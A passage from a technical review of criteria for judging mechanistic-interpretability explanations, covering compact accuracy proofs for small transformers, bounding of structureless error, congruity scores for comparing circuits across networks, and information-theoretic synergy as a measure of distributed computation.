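A proof leaves less room for argument over whether an explanation is accurate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation into a guarantee of the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

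A proof that a network's accuracy is at least b is judged by how close b comes to the true accuracy and by how much computation it takes to establish b. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation and requires no understanding of the network. Declaring that accuracy is at least zero takes no computation but is uninformative. An explanation is valuable if it allows a tighter bound for the same computation, or the same bound for less. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for testing explanations from any source. It treats the tightness of the bound as a measure of accuracy and the compactness of the proof (how little computation it takes) as a measure of simplicity.

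Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and then copies whatever it attends to. If the list contains a 9 and a 7, for example, the 9 gets about 12 times as much attention.

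The model has about 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues knew that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so they checked only sequences with at most three different numbers and derived a bound for the rest. They shortened the proof further by using more of the explanation.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
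| Use more of the explanation of the attention head | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points. All three proofs are about the same networks, so the drop comes from what the explanation leaves out.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) requires that a false explanation never produce a false guarantee. Its checking program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and must return a number no greater than the network's true accuracy, whatever the explanation. The paper points out that this prevents someone from giving the program the true accuracy as the explanation. The requirement also blocks the trick behind the triviality theorem for alignment maps, since a map that does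 the computation itself proves nothing about the original weights.

The guarantee concerns accuracy, so it doesn't matter whether one neuron or a thousand compute the answer. Researchers had explained most of how small networks do modular addition, for example, but had left the ReLU layer as a black box or listed its outputs for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the layer as a numerical integral, in which many small terms add up to approximate an area, and supports this with a formal proof. This one rule describes what the neurons do together, even though no single neuron computes the answer.

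*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from ideal cosine or square waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy at modular addition as their width goes to infinity. This proof makes the proposed algorithm more plausible, but it does not guarantee anything about a particular trained network.

### Small errors with no pattern

The main obstacle to compact proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. A trained network implements its algorithm only approximately, and the deviations can look like noise. In an ordinary ablation, a researcher replaces the unexplained parts with typical values, but a proof has to account for the worst values they could take.

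Suppose a hundred neurons each hold a/100, where a is +1 or −1, plus an error of size 0.02 and unpredictable sign. The errors typically add up to about 0.2, so the sum of the neurons almost always has the right sign. But a proof that uses only the size of the errors must cover the case where all hundred point the wrong way. They then total 2, which is enough to flip every answer, so the guaranteed accuracy is zero. A better guarantee requires either checking the errors in more detail, which makes the proof longer, or finding a pattern in them.

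Without the errors, a line of algebra would be enough to add up the hundred contributions. The difficulty in a proof comes from irregularities, and small ones have more chances to accumulate when a computation is spread over many parts.

For the transformers that find the largest number, the guarantee depends heavily on how the errors are bounded. Gross and colleagues obtained a guarantee of 63.3 percent when they used a low-rank approximation for the direct path from the last number to the output. A version that used only singular value decomposition to bound the errors took about the same number of operations but guaranteed only 0.0003 percent. In a similar comparison in Gross's slides, *Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a method that takes little computation bounded an error at about 2,732, and a somewhat more careful one bounded it at 5.67.

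*Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the failure to find a compact proof as a sign that mechanistic understanding is lacking. That is reasonable if the remainder has structure nobody has found. If the remainder is noise, there may be nothing more to understand, and a weak guarantee then reflects the limits of worst-case reasoning more than a flaw in the explanation. The slides raise the question of whether anyone wants an explanation of the noise.

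### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

All the criteria so far need an explanation or a decomposition to test. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without stating what the algorithm is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

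Nobody can list every implementation, so they generate a sample. They take a network, alter parts that play no role in the behaviour, and treat each altered copy as another implementation of the same algorithm. They then compare hidden activations, counting two networks as similar if a linear map converts one's activations into the other's. In each comparison, they ask whether a variant of one network is at least as close to its sibling, another variant of the same network, as to a variant of the other network. If q is the share of comparisons in which the sibling is at least as close, the score, called congruity, is

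congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

If the two networks use the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer about half the time, which gives a congruity of 1. If they use different algorithms, the sibling should always be closer, which gives a congruity of 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so their outputs alone could hardly distinguish the algorithms. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

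Sun and Toneva also applied the score to the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. The congruity of the largest model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, with a Pythia model of 160 million suggests that researchers could study the smaller one instead. Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with particular GPT-2 models.

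The test places no limit on how many parts carry out the algorithm, and a rotation such as the one from code A to code B does not change its result. But it still relies on linear similarity. Suppose two networks follow the same steps, but one stores a quantity along a line and the other in concentric rings. No linear map converts the rings into the line, so the test could wrongly count their algorithms as different.

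The score also depends on how researchers make the variants. If the alterations were large enough to overwhelm the original activations, variants of the same network would be no closer to each other than to variants of a different network, and any two networks would score near 1. The permutation task is a good control for this because the test separated algorithms known to differ. For the language models, Sun and Toneva altered components that earlier circuit studies had found to be irrelevant. Researchers using the method therefore don't have to state an algorithm, but someone still has to find the circuit, and any mistake in identifying it carries over to the score.

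### Information that only the parts together carry

Synergy, a measure from information theory, describes how far a system's behaviour depends on its parts jointly. Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, define it as the part of a target's dependence on several sources that no single source can account for.

For two sources and a target, let P be the true joint distribution of all three. Let P₁ be the closest distribution in which the second source adds nothing about the target once the first is known, and let P₂ be the same with the sources exchanged. Synergy is the smallest distance from P to any blend of the two:

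S = min over t of D(P ‖ Z · P₁ᵗ · P₂¹⁻ᵗ)

D is the KL divergence, t sets the balance of the blend, and Z makes its probabilities add up to 1.

When a and b in code A are the sources and their product ab is the target, knowing only one source leaves both values of the product equally likely. P₁ and P₂ therefore both spread probability evenly over the eight combinations of a, b and the target. Only four of these combinations occur, so the distance is log₂(8/4), or 1 bit. The table applies the definition to other cases from the two-neuron example.

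| Sources | Target | Total information (bits) | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of code A | a | 1 | 0 |
| Neurons of code B | a | 1 | 0 |
| Neurons of code A | ab | 1 | 1 |
| Neurons of code B | ab | 1 | 0 |
| Neurons of code A | whether a and b are both +1 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Two neurons that both hold a | a | 1 | 0 |

Code B is a distributed representation by the 1986 definition, but it has no synergy about *a*, because whenever one neuron is at zero, the other determines *a*. A hundred neurons that each hold a hundredth of *a* also have no synergy, because any one of them predicts the sum. Synergy therefore detects joint dependence, which is only one meaning of "distributed".

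The product has 1 bit of synergy in code A and none in code B, where each neuron is enough to determine whether a and b are equal. The two codes contain the same information, so the result depends on which parts the analyst treats as sources. The product and its negative have the same synergy, so the measure can't distinguish a system that computes one from a system that computes the other.

Because the definition subtracts everything that single sources can explain, simple copying does not count as collective computation. A meaningless joint function can still score highly, so a trained network would need to be compared with an untrained one.

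The number of possible interactions grows combinatorially with the number of variables, and two sources and two targets already give 16 kinds of information flow. Liardi and colleagues also show that synergies among overlapping groups can't simply be added up, so they combine their measure with an existing scheme for separating the flows. They applied it to chaotic maps, brain anatomy in over 100 mammal species, and financial markets. The brain results suggested more distributed computation in the human neocortex, and the market analysis recovered groups of related sectors.

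### Cost, scale and the analyst's choices

These methods differ greatly in what they cost and in how large a system researchers have tried them on.

| Criterion | Largest or main application | Main cost | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition | Language model with 67 million parameters | Training the subcomponents and searching for harmful removals | Weights of the losses, required robustness |
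| Description length of the diagram | Worked example with 64 inputs | Searching for shorter diagrams | Code, error limit, cost of interpretation |
| Compact proofs | Small networks trained on single tasks | Devising a proof and running its calculation | Measure of performance, set of inputs, proof strategy |
| Interpretive equivalence | Language model with 2.8 billion parameters | Finding a circuit and generating variants | Which parts are irrelevant, measure of similarity |
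| Synergy | Brain anatomy, financial markets, chaotic maps | Number of interactions to estimate | Sources, targets and their grouping |

Interpretive equivalence has been applied to the largest model partly because it tests a narrow claim. It can show that two networks probably work alike without explaining how either works. A compact proof shows more, but about a much smaller network. The computation needed to run every input grows so quickly with list length that Gross and colleagues went no further than lists of four numbers when calculating exact accuracy for comparison.

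The analyst's choices can favour some kinds of computation before anyone looks at the network. Parameter decomposition defines rank separately for each weight matrix, so, as Braun and colleagues point out, a computation spread over several layers can count as more complex than the same computation in one layer. A description code that adds length for every wire is similarly biased against spread computation, while one that describes repetition briefly favours regular sharing.

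Researchers could test some of these choices by combining the criteria. If a decomposition of the weights has found real mechanisms, a proof that uses them should be shorter or give a stronger guarantee than one that uses arbitrary pieces of the same size and number. The small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained would be practical for this test because the brute-force proof already gives their exact accuracy.
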